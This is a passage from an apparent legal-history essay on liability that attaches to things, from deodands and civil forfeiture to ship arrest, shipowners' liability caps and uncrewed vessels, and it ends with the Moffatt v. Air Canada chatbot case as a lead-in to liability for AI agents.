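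Two Acts followed in August 1846. The first abolished the deodand, and Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)* dates its royal assent to 18 August. Western Australia adopted this Act in 1849 and did not repeal it until 2014. The Fatal Accidents Act, often called Lord Campbell's Act, followed eight days after the first. The Titanic Inquiry Project's *Limitation of Liability Hearings* reproduces a copy that lawyers put in evidence after the *Titanic* sank. The second Act allowed a family to claim for a death caused by a "wrongful act, neglect, or default" if the victim could have sued had he survived.

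Together the Acts changed when a company had to pay for a death and how much. Under the deodand, it might have to pay even if it had taken every precaution, but no more than the value of the engine or wagon. Under the new law, it had to pay only if it had been careless, and it then owed the family compensation for their loss, payable from all its assets.

Several historians attribute the abolition of deodands to the railways. Elisabeth Cawthon, whom Kirton-Darling cites, describes employers, lawyers and judges applying pressure behind the scenes. The companies certainly disliked large deodands, and the timing fits. But Campbell complained that railway interests were working against his two Bills, one to abolish deodands and the other to let bereaved families sue. According to Hansard for April 1846, he had heard that one company could muster eighty votes in the Commons. The courts were already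 cancelling most large deodands, so the companies had fairly little to gain from abolition and much to lose from the families' lawsuits. They may have hoped for abolition without the second Bill, but Campbell had already said he would not abolish deodands on those terms.

Lawyers had known for centuries that the law of deodands was absurd. The Attorney General had a better complaint, that it based compensation on the value of the object rather than on the harm. The owner of an expensive locomotive that killed one man could pay far more than the owner of a cheap cart that killed three.

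Parliament could have fixed this without abolishing the deodand. In 1841 the *Monthly Law Magazine* had proposed letting juries give part of the money to the family, and in July 1846 the Attorney General himself thought some such use "very desirable". By August he had seen that lords of the manor would demand compensation if Parliament transferred their money to families, but would have no such claim if it abolished deodands altogether. Campbell had made the same point about abolition in 1845, arguing that a grant of deodands lasted only as long as deodands did. The Attorney General's remark is good evidence that the lords' property right helped to prevent Parliament from redirecting the money to families.

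Kirton-Darling instead stresses the change in who decided these cases. Under the deodand, a jury of neighbours, sitting in a pub near the scene of the death, could decide who should pay and sometimes who should benefit. The new Act moved the question to a civil court and made the family the claimant. In his view, the authorities could tolerate strange objects in the law more easily than unpredictable juries. The debates partly support him, since the Attorney General spoke of the "defective machinery" of the coroner's court. There is less support for the idea that Parliament set out to reorganise society around the family, because members spent much of their time discussing who should be liable and how to keep companies careful. Campbell hoped that juries would now read such companies "a proper lesson", in the words of Hansard for 21 August.

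Stuart Wortley, a lawyer in the Commons, worried that the poor would lose a cheap and quick source of compensation. He wanted a committee to study the subject first, but lost by 51 votes to 6. He was partly right. Courts required families to prove a financial loss, many poor people could not afford the legal steps, and judges treated workers as having accepted the dangers of their jobs. Railway passengers' families did better. But few families had ever been able to count on a deodand, so the Act probably took away less than Wortley feared.

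### Did these rules have a common origin?

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, traced all these practices to revenge in *The Common Law* (1881). He thought early law grew out of injured people's desire to get hold of whatever had hurt them, whether a slave, an ox or a falling tree. The owner had to stop protecting it or pay to appease the victim. In time, payment became the owner's main duty, which he could avoid by surrendering whatever had caused the harm. Later lawyers, who no longer felt anger towards animals and objects, explained surrender as a sensible limit on liability.

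Holmes's best evidence was that liability followed the culprit to a new owner. A law aimed at careless owners would have held liable whoever owned the slave when he did the damage, but Roman law held the buyer liable. Holmes found the same focus on the thing that did the harm in the deodand, and in a law of King Alfred under which a tree that killed a man at work went to his family. He extended the argument to admiralty law, where a court can seize a ship for damage even when its owner is not personally liable. Sailors name ships and call them "she", and Holmes described a ship as "the most living of inanimate things". He believed that judges still half treated the ship as the wrongdoer, whatever commercial reasons they gave.

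Buckland's *The Slave as Man* (reissued 2010) supports the Roman part of this story. It also traces noxal liability to private vengeance, with payment beginning as an agreed settlement and later becoming a right. But Ulpian's remark about animals and reason shows that Roman lawyers could keep the rule long after they had stopped blaming animals. This fits Holmes's larger point that rules outlive the beliefs behind them.

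Historians are less sure about England. According to Kirton-Darling, Geoffrey MacCormack thinks the evidence does not allow a firm conclusion about the deodand's origin, and doubts that juries were declaring objects evil. Sutton thinks it may have begun as compensation for the family and gradually turned into forfeiture, which would make revenge on the object a poor explanation of how it worked. Kirton-Darling adds that an object such as a cart came up at the end of an inquiry into how someone had died and was not itself put on trial, whereas courts on the Continent prosecuted animals.

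The link to ships is weaker still. Alexander and colleagues mention the deodand only as a possible ancestor of lawsuits against things. Many maritime historians instead explain ship arrest as a way to make absent owners appear and provide security. English lawyers also exempted ships in salt water from the deodand, which is odd if the admiralty claim descended from it, though the exemption may only reflect the boundary between two sets of courts. Even so, Holmes showed more convincingly that the rules resemble one another than that one grew out of another.

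### When a government sues the property

American judges have continued to speak of guilty property in civil forfeiture cases. In such a case, a government brings an action in rem against property it connects with a crime, and keeps the property if it wins. The case title names the property as the defendant. In 1941, for example, the United States sued some packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness.

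In *The Palmyra* (1827), the Supreme Court laid down the basic rule that the government could proceed against a ship without first convicting a person. The US Navy had captured an armed ship on suspicion of piracy, and the ship's defenders objected that no court had convicted anybody. Justice Joseph Story answered that in such a case the law regards the thing "primarily" as the offender.

Under this reasoning, owners who did nothing wrong can lose their property. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), a company had leased a yacht to two people in Puerto Rico, and the authorities seized it after finding marijuana on board. The Supreme Court let the government keep the yacht, although the company had known nothing about the drugs. The Court reviewed the history of the deodand, while admitting that it had never become part of American common law. It also gave a more modern reason,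 that the risk of forfeiture makes owners careful about whom they lend to. It suggested that an owner who had done everything reasonable to prevent the crime might have a defence.

That defence did not help Tina Bennis. She and her husband owned an old Pontiac, which they had bought for $600, and he used it to meet a prostitute in Detroit. Michigan took the car and gave her nothing for her share. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture by five votes to four, although she had not known he would do this. Deterrence is a weak argument here. A leasing company can check its customers and write conditions into the contract, but it is hard to see how a wife should guard against a use of the family car that she has no reason to expect.

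The modern rule is harsher on innocent owners than the Roman one was. A Roman owner who had known nothing of the wrong could always pay for the damage and keep the slave, so he never had to give up a valuable worker over a small theft. The yacht company had no right to keep its boat by paying for whatever harm the marijuana had done.

Legislatures have since softened the law. Congress gave innocent owners a general defence in most federal forfeiture cases in 2000, and many states have one too. Innocent owners may still wait a long time to get their property back. Halima Culley's son was driving her car in Alabama in 2019 when police arrested him for marijuana possession and seized the car. Police took Lena Sutton's car after finding methamphetamine in it while a friend was driving. Both women got their cars back as innocent owners, but only after more than a year. They argued that the Constitution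 entitled them to an early hearing on whether the state could keep the cars while the forfeiture cases were pending. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three, holding that the state owed them a timely forfeiture hearing but no separate hearing before it.

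## How can a ship be sued?

Admiralty courts in Britain, the United States and other common-law countries let the victim of a collision bring an action in rem against the ship, whose owner may be far away and own nothing else. The court can hold the ship in port and sell it.

Civil-law countries have no such action. *Bring the vessel to court* (Corcione, 2013) explains that in France a creditor sues the owner and seizes the ship like any of his other property, even over a debt unrelated to shipping. A legal system can therefore arrest ships without treating them as defendants. English and American judges have long disagreed about whether their own courts really treat ships as defendants.

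### From the collision to the sale

Suppose the crew of a freighter carelessly ram a trawler. The trawler's owner acquires a maritime lien, a claim on the freighter that exists before anyone goes to court. In the leading case, *The Bold Buccleugh* (1851), the judges said that the claim "travels with the thing, into whosesoever possession it may come." If the freighter's owner sells it to someone who has never heard of the accident, the trawler's owner can still claim against it. Roman law likewise let a victim pursue whoever had bought the slave who harmed him. The lien can lapse if the victim waits too long to enforce it.

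Sailors also have a maritime lien for their wages, and salvors have one for rescuing a ship. Many other creditors have only a statutory claim, which usually requires a liable person with the right connection to the ship. A merchant in England who had supplied a foreign ship on credit was in this position in the nineteenth century. Cremean (2024), in *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam*, quotes Lord Watson's 1886 ruling that such a creditor could not sue the ship unless it was still "the property of his debtor" when he started the case. A sale the day before he sued therefore ended his claim against the ship, while a sale the day after did not.

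A maritime lien attaches only to the ship involved in the events. A statutory claim has an advantage here, because some countries let the creditor proceed against a different ship. The Australian statute at issue in the Federal Court's *The Ship “Gem of Safaga” v Euroceanica (UK) Ltd* (2010) allows this if the same person has the necessary connection with both ships.

The claimant starts the case and serves the papers on the ship, traditionally by fixing them to the mast. The ship has to be within the court's territory at the time. An officer of the court can then arrest it, after which nobody may move it. An idle ship loses money every day, so the owner usually offers a guarantee to get it released. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Comandate Marine Corp v Pan Australia Shipping Pty Ltd* (2006), a charterer, Pan, had the *Comandate* arrested on 9 June 2006 over a dispute with its owner.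 The owner produced a letter of guarantee on 13 June, and the ship was released the next day.

An owner who comes to court to defend the claim risks being ordered to pay all of it if he is personally liable, even if the claim is for $12 million and the ship is worth $3 million. If he stays away, the judgment applies only to the ship. The claimant can still sue him personally for the other $9 million, but may have to do so in a country where he has money. The bank that financed the ship, or someone who bought it after the case began, can come to court to protect an interest in it without becoming liable for the debt.

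The case can go ahead even if nobody appears in court to defend the ship. Sir George Jessel, an English judge, remarked in 1881 that a claimant could win judgment against a ship "without a single person being named". By contrast, a Roman harmed by a slave who belonged to no one had no claim. But the admiralty claimant still needs a ship that is in port and worth something to a buyer.

If nobody pays or gives security, the court sells the ship. Under US law (*46 USC 31326*), the sale ends every existing claim on the ship, including claims the buyer could not have known about. The creditors have the same claims on the sale money instead. This should help them as well as the buyer, since few people would pay full price for a ship that another creditor might later arrest.

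A court in the next port may not accept that the old claims have gone. BIMCO (2026), a shipping association, welcomed the Beijing Convention as a way to reduce this uncertainty. Clyde & Co's *The Beijing Convention and South Africa* (2026) describes its aim as limited to making member states recognise that one another's court sales give the buyer clean title. The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL, reported that the convention took effect on 17 February for its first members, Barbados, El Salvador and Spain (*The Beijing Convention on the Judicial Sale of Ships Enters into Force*, 2026), and that it would bind Panama from 15 September (*Panama ratifies the Beijing Convention on the Judicial Sale of Ships*, 2026). In most other countries, the buyer still depends on local law.

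### Who gets paid first?

Suppose a court sells a ship for $20 million. A collision victim has a claim for $12 million, and a bank is owed $15 million under a mortgage on the ship. Leaving costs aside, the victim's lien ranks first, so the victim gets $12 million and the bank gets the remaining $8 million. The bank has to pursue the borrower for the other $7 million. If the mortgage ranked first, the bank would get $15 million and the victim only $5 million.

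Under American law, according to an official note in the US Code, a ship mortgage that meets the statutory conditions ranks ahead of many other claims but behind the court's costs and the "preferred maritime liens", which include liens for collision damage. The bank that holds the mortgage is better placed than the collision victim to prepare for a loss. Before it lends, it can inspect the ship, insist on insurance and charge more interest, whereas the victim did not choose any involvement with the ship. But the bank cannot protect itself completely, because a lien can arise at sea without anyone registering it.

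The shipowner is paid last. In the example he gets nothing, though without the mortgage he would get $8 million. When a creditor sued a Roman owner over a slave's fund, the owner came first, because he deducted what the slave owed him before the creditor got anything. If the $20 million were such a fund and the $15 million were the slave's debt to his owner, the owner would keep $15 million and the creditor would get $5 million. A shipowner cannot improve his position by calling himself a creditor of the ship.

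Even a victim who ranks first will not be paid in full if the ship is worth less than his claim. If it sold for $9 million, he would take everything and still be $3 million short. He could sue the owner for the rest if the owner was personally liable, although legal limits on shipowners' liability might reduce the amount.

### The pilot whom the law required

In July 1863 the British steamship *China* left New York for Liverpool with a local pilot in charge. State law required foreign ships to take one. Just outside Sandy Hook, the pilot ran the *China* into an incoming brig, the *Kentucky*, and sank it. The crew had obeyed his orders, and he alone was at fault. The *Kentucky*'s owners sued the steamship. The *China*'s owners replied that they should not be held responsible for a pilot the law had forced on them.

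The US Supreme Court nevertheless held the ship liable in *The China* (1868). Justice Noah Swayne wrote that a claim against the pilot would often be "a mere delusion" because he could not pay for serious damage, so victims of the worst accidents would be the most likely to go without compensation. Swayne also pointed out that the pilot worked for the ship's benefit, that its owner paid him, and that the captain could step in if the pilot was drunk or plainly incompetent.

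Swayne based the ship's liability on maritime law rather than employment law, although these points might seem to make the pilot an employee like any other. He held that the collision itself had put a lien on the *China*. Lawyers call this approach personification, because it treats the ship as the wrongdoer and the defendant, whether or not its owner is liable. Two other justices agreed that the *China* had to pay, but on the more ordinary ground that New York's law had not really compelled the captain to hand over control, so the pilot's fault was no excuse.

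The same court later confirmed that an owner in this position is not personally liable. In December 1892 a French liner, *La Bretagne*, struck a pier in New York harbour while a compulsory pilot was in charge, causing more than $13,000 of damage. Admiralty courts did not then hear claims for damage on land, so the pier's owner brought an ordinary lawsuit against the shipping company. The US Supreme Court ruled for the company in *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901). It reasoned that an employer is liable for a worker because he has chosen him and can give him orders, and the company had not chosen this pilot.

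If *La Bretagne* had hit a barge next to the pier instead, the barge's owner could have claimed against the liner, and the company would have had to pay for the damage, up to the liner's value, or lose the liner. In cases like these, personification lets a victim collect from a blameless owner whom the victim could not successfully sue in person. The pier's owner could not do this because claims for damage to a pier belonged in other courts until 1948, when Congress allowed admiralty courts to hear them.

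English judges at the time took the opposite view, holding that neither the ship nor its owner had to pay if a compulsory pilot was solely to blame. One of those judges, Sir Robert Phillimore, nevertheless called the law "fruitful of injustice". His complaint is evidence that the American rule met a real need, whether or not a ship can be guilty.

### Is the owner the real defendant?

Under the rival procedural theory, courts arrest a ship to make its owner come and answer the claim. English judges increasingly favoured this theory after *The Dictator* (1892), which confirmed that an owner who appears in court can be liable for more than the ship is worth. If only the ship had done wrong, courts would have no obvious reason to let the claimant recover from the owner's other property.

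The UK's highest court took the procedural theory much further in a case about a cargo of munitions. In 1987 a fire broke out on the *Indian Grace* as it carried the munitions from Sweden to India. The crew threw some overboard, and much of the rest was damaged. According to the case summary *Republic of India and Others v India Steamship Co Ltd*, the Indian government won about £6,000 in an Indian court for 51 missing shells and one other small item. In London it claimed £2.6 million for the whole cargo, in an action in rem served on another ship owned by the same company.

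The company relied on a 1982 Act that bars anyone who has won a judgment abroad from suing the same party in England over the same matter. India answered that it had sued the company in the first case and a ship in the second. In October 1997 the House of Lords rejected this argument in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, and India lost the chance to recover the £2.6 million. Lord Steyn held that the owners are parties to an action in rem from the beginning, even if they never come to court.

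Lord Steyn thought the idea of the ship as defendant had once served a purpose. Rival English courts used to issue orders that stopped the admiralty court from hearing claims against people, but these orders did not cover claims against ships. Admiralty judges could therefore keep their cases by saying that the ship was the defendant. They no longer needed to do this after Parliament merged the courts in the 1870s, and Lord Steyn compared the old fiction to scaffolding that a builder can take down once the building is finished.

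This is a plausible account of why English judges talked about ships as they did, but Lord Steyn deliberately left maritime liens out of it. Teare, in *The Admiralty Action In Rem and the House of Lords*, objects that the decision cannot explain why a lien survives a sale. Someone who buys the freighter after it has rammed the trawler has done nothing wrong and owes the victim nothing, so it makes little sense to say that the victim is really suing him. Corcione agrees, and also thinks the procedural theory cannot explain why a claimant may arrest a different ship belonging to the person who is liable. But that kind of arrest seems to support the theory, because the second ship was nowhere near the accident and the obvious reason to arrest it is to put pressure on its owner.

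In the *Comandate* case, the Federal Court of Australia refused to follow Lord Steyn. Pan and the owner of the *Comandate* had agreed to settle disputes by arbitration in London. After Pan arrested the *Comandate*, the owner started its own action in rem against the *Boomerang I*, a ship Pan was using. Pan argued that the owner had given up its right to arbitrate by suing Pan in court. Justice James Allsop replied that the owner had sued the ship, not Pan, and that the action would remain against the ship alone unless the person liable came to court to defend it.

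Allsop was mainly worried about claimants who win against a ship but still go unpaid. Suppose the owner does not appear in court, and a creditor with a $5 million claim gets judgment against the ship. Banks and other creditors then come forward with higher-ranking claims, and the first creditor receives only $200,000 from the ship's sale. If the first case counted as a case against the owner, the creditor could not sue the owner for the remaining $4.8 million. An owner could even arrange for friendly creditors to use up the sale money. Allsop said Lord Steyn's approach could turn an action in rem into "a dangerous lottery". One of the other two judges agreed with him, and the third left the point open.

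This is a strong practical reason to keep the two actions separate, and one can accept it without believing that ships commit wrongs. Allsop accepted that the procedural theory explained much of Australian law. In his view, that theory depends on the separation, because the claimant can put pressure on the owner only if the owner still owes the debt personally after losing the ship.

### Should the ship pay when its owner owes nothing?

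Australian courts treat the ship as the defendant, but a claim against it (an action in rem) generally fails if its owners are not liable. A judge of Australia's High Court stated this rule in *The Lastrigoni* (1974), and Cremean wants Australia to abandon it. He traces it to an English case of 1893, in which a captain had bought supplies without authority to use the shipowner's credit. Lord Watson decided that the captain had no lien, and then said more broadly that no maritime lien could secure a sum the owner did not personally owe.

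Cremean is right that Lord Watson did not need to go so far. His argument from *The Utopia*, decided later that year, is weaker. The judges accepted that a ship could be liable when its present owners were not, but they were thinking of a ship that had changed hands after a collision, and they still required negligence by the earlier owners or their employees. *The Ripon City* (1897) supports him better. There, an English judge said that a lien could sometimes bind a ship whose owner had neither incurred the debt nor employed whoever did the damage. Another English judge later added that the person liable must have had the ship with the owner's permission, since without this limit a thief could burden a stolen ship with debts.

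American courts don't need this argument. In *The Barnstable* (1901), the Supreme Court held a ship liable for the negligence of a crew hired by a charterer, although the owner had done nothing wrong. Burke's *Maritime Liens* quotes Judge Learned Hand's objection that a fiction does not justify "taking one man's property to satisfy another man's wrong".

*In Defense of Unpopular Virtues* (Davies 2000) has the best answer to Hand, though it applies only to cargo. A shipowner often charters the ship to another company, which finds customers and issues bills of lading, the documents that list the cargo and the terms for carrying it. A customer may therefore have a contract with the charterer but not with the owner. American courts assume that the ship accepts these bills once loading is complete, so a customer whose cargo arrives ruined can claim against the ship.

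Suppose a coffee exporter loses a cargo worth $400,000 and the charterer has gone bankrupt. The exporter may know nothing about the charterer's agreement with the owner, but the owner negotiated it and could have asked the charterer for a guarantee. Davies argues that the American rule puts the liability on the people best able to settle who should finally bear it. His argument works well here because the owner chose the charterer. It is weaker for *The China*, whose owners could not choose their pilot, although they chose to trade with New York and could insure against accidents there.

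Even American courts normally require someone to have been at fault. In September 1957 Jesse Noel, a marine surveyor, was inspecting the *William Bevan*, a government steamship that was in a Virginia shipyard on its way back to the reserve fleet. He climbed the side of a cargo space to look at a beam and fell when a metal clip broke in his hand. The clip had a defect under its paint that even a very close inspection would probably have missed.

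Noel sued the government and the company that had chartered the ship, but the trial judge found that neither had been negligent. American maritime law also lets some people recover compensation without proving negligence if a ship is unseaworthy, meaning unfit for its normal use. That rule did not help Noel, because the *William Bevan* was out of service. He therefore made a separate claim against the ship, on the theory that it could do wrong by itself.

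In *Noel v. Isbrandtsen Co.* (1961), Chief Judge Simon Sobeloff of the Fourth Circuit rejected this theory. He asked why lawyers had spent so much time arguing about negligence and seaworthiness if the ship had to pay anyway. That practice is good evidence of what the law was, but it does not show that Noel should have borne the loss. The victim of an AI agent would be in much the same position if nobody behind the agent had been careless. Treating the agent as the defendant would help such a victim only if the law also made it liable without anyone's fault.

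Sobeloff explained that someone had done wrong in all the older cases. The pilot of the *China* and the crew of the *Barnstable* had been negligent. Justice Story called the ship itself the offender in *The Palmyra*, a piracy case, but the government did not get to keep the ship because the justices were evenly divided on whether its crew had committed piracy.

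## Did suing the ship reduce what its owner had to pay?

Arresting a ship does not by itself reduce what its owner has to pay. Separate laws let shipowners cap their liability. People easily confuse arrest with these caps because a cap may depend on the value of the ship that a court can arrest.

Suppose a careless crew does $50 million of damage with a ship worth $20 million, and the owner has enough other money to cover the rest. Without a cap, the victims can recover the full $50 million. If the law caps the owner's liability at $12 million, they get $12 million in total, whether they sue the ship, the owner or both. Arresting the ship still helps to make sure they are paid that amount.

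Burke describes a claim against a blameless owner's ship, as in *The China*, as another form of limited liability, but this form increases what the victim can collect.

Under the main international convention capping shipowners' liability, once an owner has put up the capped sum, a court can release ships that claimants have arrested. Anyone who claims a share of that sum cannot pursue the owner's other assets.

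### The *Titanic* and the American cap

Parliament capped English shipowners' liability in 1734. Carey (2024), in *Pushing the limits*, quotes Parliament's stated aim of preventing "any discouragement to merchants" who might invest in ships. The US Congress followed in 1851 with an Act that still applies. It limits the owner's liability to the value of the ship at the end of the voyage plus the "pending freight", meaning the fares and cargo charges for that voyage.

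The owner loses this cap on liability if the fault was within his "privity or knowledge". If the owner is a company, courts ask what its managers knew or should have found out. A helmsman's mistake in mid-ocean normally leaves the cap in place, but the owner may lose it if a manager sends out a ship knowing that its steering is faulty.

Because the Act values the ship after the accident, an owner whose ship sinks may owe very little. When the White Star Line's *Titanic* sank in April 1912, only some lifeboats were left. Their value, together with the fares and freight, made a fund of about $92,000 against claims of more than $16 million, so someone with a $10,000 claim could have expected roughly $55.

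White Star was a British company, and Britain's cap, already based on a ship's tonnage, would have produced a fund of millions of dollars. But in 1914 the US Supreme Court, in an opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes, let the company use the American cap.

The claimants still had some hope of breaking the cap because White Star's chairman, Bruce Ismay, had been on board and the captain had shown him an ice warning. In 1916 the company settled for $664,000, about seven times the fund but four cents for each dollar claimed. In 1935 Congress added a minimum for deaths and injuries, based on tonnage, and left the old rule in place for property damage.

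### The *Dali*

On March 26, 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power as it left Baltimore and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. Within days, its owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to cap their liability at about $43.7 million. This was the ship's estimated value after the disaster, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026).

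The companies have since paid or promised far more than the cap. The federal government claimed $103.1 million for its response to the disaster, mainly clearing the channel, and settled for $102 million in October 2024 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit Against Owner*). Louisiana Law Review's *The Bridge is Falling* suggests that the cap probably covered at least part of that claim, so an exemption from the cap would not fully explain the settlement. In May 2026 Maryland settled for $2.25 billion, about 51 times the cap. The families of the dead also settled, on unpublished terms.

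No court has decided whether the companies can limit their liability. Judge James Bredar was due to begin a trial on that question on June 1, 2026, but postponed it indefinitely because most of the claims had settled (*Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle*, The Maritime Executive, 2026). Federal prosecutors have charged Synergy and one of its superintendents over the ship's operation and over false information given to investigators. Lawyers for the city and county of Baltimore say that a conviction would rule out the cap on liability.

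On August 25, Bredar dismissed claims by dockworkers who had lost work and by businesses that had lost trade when the port closed. He applied a 1927 Supreme Court decision about a damaged propeller, under which people generally cannot claim for purely financial losses caused by damage to somebody else's property. The dockworkers would therefore have got nothing from this lawsuit even if the companies' liability had been unlimited. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) lists the remaining claims: the city's for a water main under the river, the county's for its waterways and shoreline, and four for cargo.

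The companies may have paid so much more than the cap because they expected to lose its protection. Investigators had traced the blackout to a single loose wire and called the disaster entirely preventable, and the criminal charges concern the manager's own conduct. Maryland also says it looked at how much insurance the companies had, which suggests the insurance mattered more to the final sum than the damaged ship's value. The settlement terms could give the companies some of the money back (WCBM, *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement*, 2026). Maryland is still pursuing the ship's builder, Hyundai.

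Even so, a cap gives a defendant some advantage in negotiations, even when a court might decide it doesn't apply. Maryland could afford five outside law firms and two years of litigation. A family that has one claim and has lost the income of the person who died is much less able to wait for a court to rule on the cap.

### A cap that is almost impossible to break

Most shipping countries outside the United States base the cap on the ship's tonnage, so the cap does not shrink when the ship sinks. By 2024, according to Carey, 64 states with about 70 per cent of the world's tonnage had joined the latest version of this system, a 1996 update of a 1976 convention.

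Under the earlier rules, an owner could lose the cap on its liability through ordinary carelessness by its management. In the 1960s, the English courts made the brewer Guinness pay in full after its ship *Lady Gwendolen* hit an anchored vessel in thick fog on the River Mersey. The captain had not been paying attention to the radar, and Guinness had never instructed him in its use or pointed out the official advice about it.

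In 1976 governments agreed to raise the limits on owners' liability in return for making them much harder to break. The claimant now has to prove that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly while knowing that such a loss would probably result. Recklessness by the captain does not count unless he is also the owner.

The *Solong* case shows how much this protects a shipowner. On March 10, 2025, the *Solong*, a small container ship, hit the tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was anchored off the English coast with a cargo of jet fuel. The tanker had been visible on the *Solong*'s radar for more than half an hour. One of the *Solong*'s crew died, and a jury later convicted its captain of gross negligence manslaughter. The tanker's owners argued that someone in the *Solong*'s management must have known how dangerously he ran the ship.

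In *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*, the judge, Baker (2026), rejected this defence without a trial because only speculation supported it. He described the right to limit as "virtually unbreakable". The lawyers had found only one English case in which a claimant had broken the 1976 cap, and in that case the man behind the shipowning company had ordered the crew to sink the ship. All the *Solong* claimants will have to share about $20 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision*.

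The shipowners wanted an even stricter test, under which claimants would have to prove that management foresaw a collision with this particular tanker. Baker rejected it because, under it, an owner who ordered his crew to ram a ship would keep the cap if he did not know which ship they would hit.

The tanker's owners had reason to complain, because the evidence of what the managers knew was in the managers' own records, and Baker would not let the case continue in the hope that those records would reveal something. This approach saves innocent owners from long and expensive searches, but it also leaves a guilty owner fairly safe if the only evidence against him is in his own office.

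The Supreme Court of Canada went further still in 2014. A fisherman had twice deliberately cut an undersea telecommunications cable that caught on his gear. The court let him keep the cap on his liability because he had not intended the resulting loss. But it also held that his insurer did not have to pay, so his victim had only a capped claim, with no insurance to cover it.

### One company for each ship

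The *Solong* belonged to a company named after the ship. The majority owner, Ernst Russ of Hamburg, manages 26 ships. Many shipping groups put each vessel in its own company, so claimants can usually recover only from that company's assets. This limits liability separately from the limit based on the ship's tonnage.

A 1952 convention let claimants arrest either the ship that had caused the loss or another ship with the same owner, known as a sister ship. Suppose a family runs ten ships through one company, and one of them sinks after a collision. The victim can arrest any of the other nine. If each ship belongs to a separate company, he normally can't, because the company that owes him money has no other ship. Breaking the limitation cap may not help him either, because his claim, though now unlimited, is still against a company whose only ship has sunk.

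English courts have mostly accepted this arrangement. In *The Evpo Agnic* (1988), the Court of Appeal refused to treat two ships as sister ships merely because the same people controlled the companies that owned them, though it left room to intervene if the separate ownership was a sham. Since 1983, South Africa has instead let a claimant arrest an "associated" ship if whoever controls its owner also controlled the company that owned the ship the claim arose from. The revised arrest convention of 1999 did not adopt this rule.

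Other conventions dealt with the problem by requiring insurance. A 2001 convention on spills of ships' fuel requires larger ships to carry pollution insurance and lets victims claim directly from the insurer. The number of companies in the group then matters much less, at least up to the insured amount. But these conventions cover only certain kinds of harm, which did not include most of the harm from the *Solong*'s collision with a tanker at anchor.

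### Are the caps justified?

Carey gives the usual defence of capping shipowners' liability. Without a cap, owners might be unable to buy insurance and could face ruin on every voyage, or they would pay much higher premiums and pass the cost on to buyers of imported goods. Investors would have less reason to finance ships. Claimants get something in return for the cap, because an owner who wants to limit his liability usually has to set up a fund with money or a guarantee. In the *Solong* case, the insurer's written undertaking was enough.

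English judges who apply the caps on shipowners' liability have had reservations about them. Lord Denning said there was "not much justice in this rule" but justified it by its convenience. Sir Barry Sheen observed that one shipowner may be denied full compensation from another solely because of the cap.

The insurance argument is a good reason to cap liability at roughly the amount insurers will cover at a reasonable price. It is a poor defence of the American cap, since the *Dali* companies settled one claim for 51 times that cap. It also fits badly with the case of the *Wakashio*, a bulk carrier that ran onto a reef in Mauritius in 2020 and spilled about 1,000 tonnes of oil. Mauritius had joined only the older version of the convention, which set the limit at 13 million special drawing rights, a unit based on several major currencies. The owner asked a court there to apply that limit,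 although the ship was already insured for 46.5 million.

### Ships with nobody on board

Lawyers have begun to ask how the caps would apply when software or a distant control room steers the ship. A Norwegian grocery distributor and a fertiliser maker have ordered vessels designed to sail without a crew. Businesses like these are likely to hire contractors to run their ships, so it matters who besides the owner can use the caps.

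The 1976 convention's cap on liability covers a ship's "operator". In *The Stema Barge II* (2021), the English Court of Appeal held that a company needs some management and control of the vessel to count as an operator, and that working its machinery or supplying a crew is not enough. The court saw no reason to treat an uncrewed vessel differently. A remote control centre that takes all the decisions might therefore be covered, while one that only carries out the owner's instructions might not.

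Carey thinks that software suppliers fall outside the convention, because they neither control the ship nor, in her view, count as people for whom the owner is responsible. If she is right, a victim could sue the supplier for the full loss. She cites a case in which a tug caught fire while helping a tanker into an oil terminal in Shetland, and the tanker hit the jetty. The House of Lords held the tug's builder liable for negligence.

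Carey wants companies that operate remote-controlled ships to have the same right to limit their liability as conventional operators. She also discusses a proposal to extend a cap to software suppliers. Similar pressure led governments to protect captains and crews in 1957, after a passenger had got round a shipping company's protection by suing the captain of the *Himalaya*. But a software company may have far more money than a captain, and may be the only defendant whose liability is uncapped. Carey argues that limits would assure claimants that insurance was in place. A cap can make insurance cheaper, but victims can rely on that insurance only if the law also requires the company to buy it.

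Even a capped payment depends on somebody being liable. Collision law normally requires fault, which may be very hard to find if the owner maintained the ship properly and the software made an unexpected decision. Carey suggested in an earlier paper, *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* (2023), that strict liability, which does not require fault, may be the logical solution. She drew on the maritime lawyer Barış Soyer, who argues that courts would otherwise spend a great deal of time and money dividing the blame among the companies behind a complex system. Under strict liability, a victim would at least have a claim, though the cap would limit it. Without strict liability, a cap could reduce the victim's claim against the supplier and leave him with no claim against the owner.

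Software also makes it harder to count accidents. The convention gives claimants a separate fund for each "distinct occasion". In *The Schwan* (1892), a ship hit two others within a short time, and the court allowed two funds because the crew had made two mistakes. If a faulty update made an uncrewed ship misjudge distances and hit a ferry at noon and a pier at three, the owner could argue that the software fault was the only mistake, so the ferry company and the pier's owner must share one fund. Carey expects such disputes to become harder when one control centre watches a whole fleet.

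## Who answers today when an AI agent causes harm?

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after the trip. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

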